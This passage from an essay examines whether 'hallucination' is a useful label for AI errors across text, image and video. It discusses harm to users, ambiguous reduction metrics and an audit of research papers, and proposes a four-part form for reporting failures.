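Similar harm to users may be the strongest reason to keep the word. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) treats AI hallucinations as a distinct form of misinformation because they can mislead people without anyone intending it. In one of Shao's examples, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, the kind of excuse that critics of humanising language fear. In 2024 a tribunal ordered the airline to pay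 damages. Shao also cites Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, which added invented content to transcripts of medical conversations.

Shao suggests that people believe such outputs because they sound fluent and confident, but acknowledges that researchers still need to test this. The explanation could also apply to images, since a sharpened photograph can look more reliable than the blurred original even though the added detail is invented. An invented refund policy and an invented face may pose similar problems for someone who writes a public warning or decides who should pay compensation, even though their causes differ.

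This reason covers only some of the failures called hallucinations. A six-fingered hand on a greeting card misleads nobody. A viewer who notices the bending carriage may become more suspicious of the clip, which helps if someone is presenting it as real. If we group failures by the harm of being misled, the false birthday belongs with the second track at Glenfinnan, but many malformed pictures are left out.

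### How a shared word misleads

Liu and colleagues ask what it means to report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". Suppose a company finds 1,000 faulty images from its generator: 600 don't match the prompt, 250 contain malformed objects, and 150 get details of real places wrong. The company then improves how the generator follows prompts, which cuts the mismatches to 200 and changes nothing else. The total falls to 600, so the company can truthfully announce a 40% reduction, even though a customer generating pictures of people will see as many malformed hands as before.

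The same thing can happen within text. GPT-5-mini gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini because it declined to answer more often, rather than because it knew more. This is more useful to someone who needs to avoid false statements than to someone who needs the facts.

Researchers often leave this sort of ambiguity unresolved. Of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues examined, only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressions of uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 recent methods, the detectors flagged replies that expressed doubt more often than they flagged confident errors. A company that bought such a detector to catch confident falsehoods could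 easily overestimate its value.

A vague word can also lead people to the wrong remedy. About 15% of the papers in the audit concluded that models needed outside knowledge. Most of those papers did not test whether a different wording, instruction or setting would have produced the right answer, so some of the errors may have needed only a better prompt.

The risk is greater across media. An engineer who reads that web search reduces hallucinations might add it to an image generator to improve how it draws hands, where search is unlikely to help much. Search can also introduce errors. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The system had found and used a source, so the remedy in that case would be to choose better sources rather than add more.

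Switching to "confabulation" or "undesirable output" would not solve these problems. A 40% reduction in undesirable output would be just as ambiguous, because the main fault is using any single word as a unit of measurement.

"Hallucination" can therefore stay as a heading for a library search or a general warning, unless the objection about stigma outweighs the convenience. A test result, incident report or contract should also name the type of error, so that readers can tell whether a result or remedy applies to their own case.

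### A form for reporting a failure

A short report needs four entries: the medium of the failed output, the reference the evaluator checked it against, the claim, and the suspected cause. The entry for the claim records whether anyone put the faulty feature forward as true, and who did. The entry for the cause should include how good the evidence is, so that readers don't mistake a guess for a finding.

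| | False birthday | Six-fingered hand | Bending carriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Medium** | Text | Image | Video |
| **Reference** | Facts of the world: a reliable record of the person's birth | The prompt, which asked for an ordinary hand | Physical behaviour of real carriages, which the user did not ask to change |
| **Claim or none** | Claim: the chatbot presented the date as the answer | None on a greeting card; a claim in an anatomy textbook | None in a sample of Sora's work; a claim if a film-maker uses it as footage |
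| **Suspected cause** | The date was rare or absent in training, and scoring rewarded a guess; rewording the question would test this | An overly smooth score or parts generated too separately; experiments have not settled which | Unknown for Sora; in Wan 2.1, weak influence between distant positions contributes to faulty motion |

The entries can change with new evidence or a new use of the output. If the chatbot gives the right birthday when a tester rewords the question, the suspected cause changes from knowledge the model lacks to knowledge it failed to use, and the developer should try changing the prompt before paying for a search system. If a publisher puts the greeting-card hand in an anatomy textbook, the claim and the reference change, but the suspected cause stays the same.
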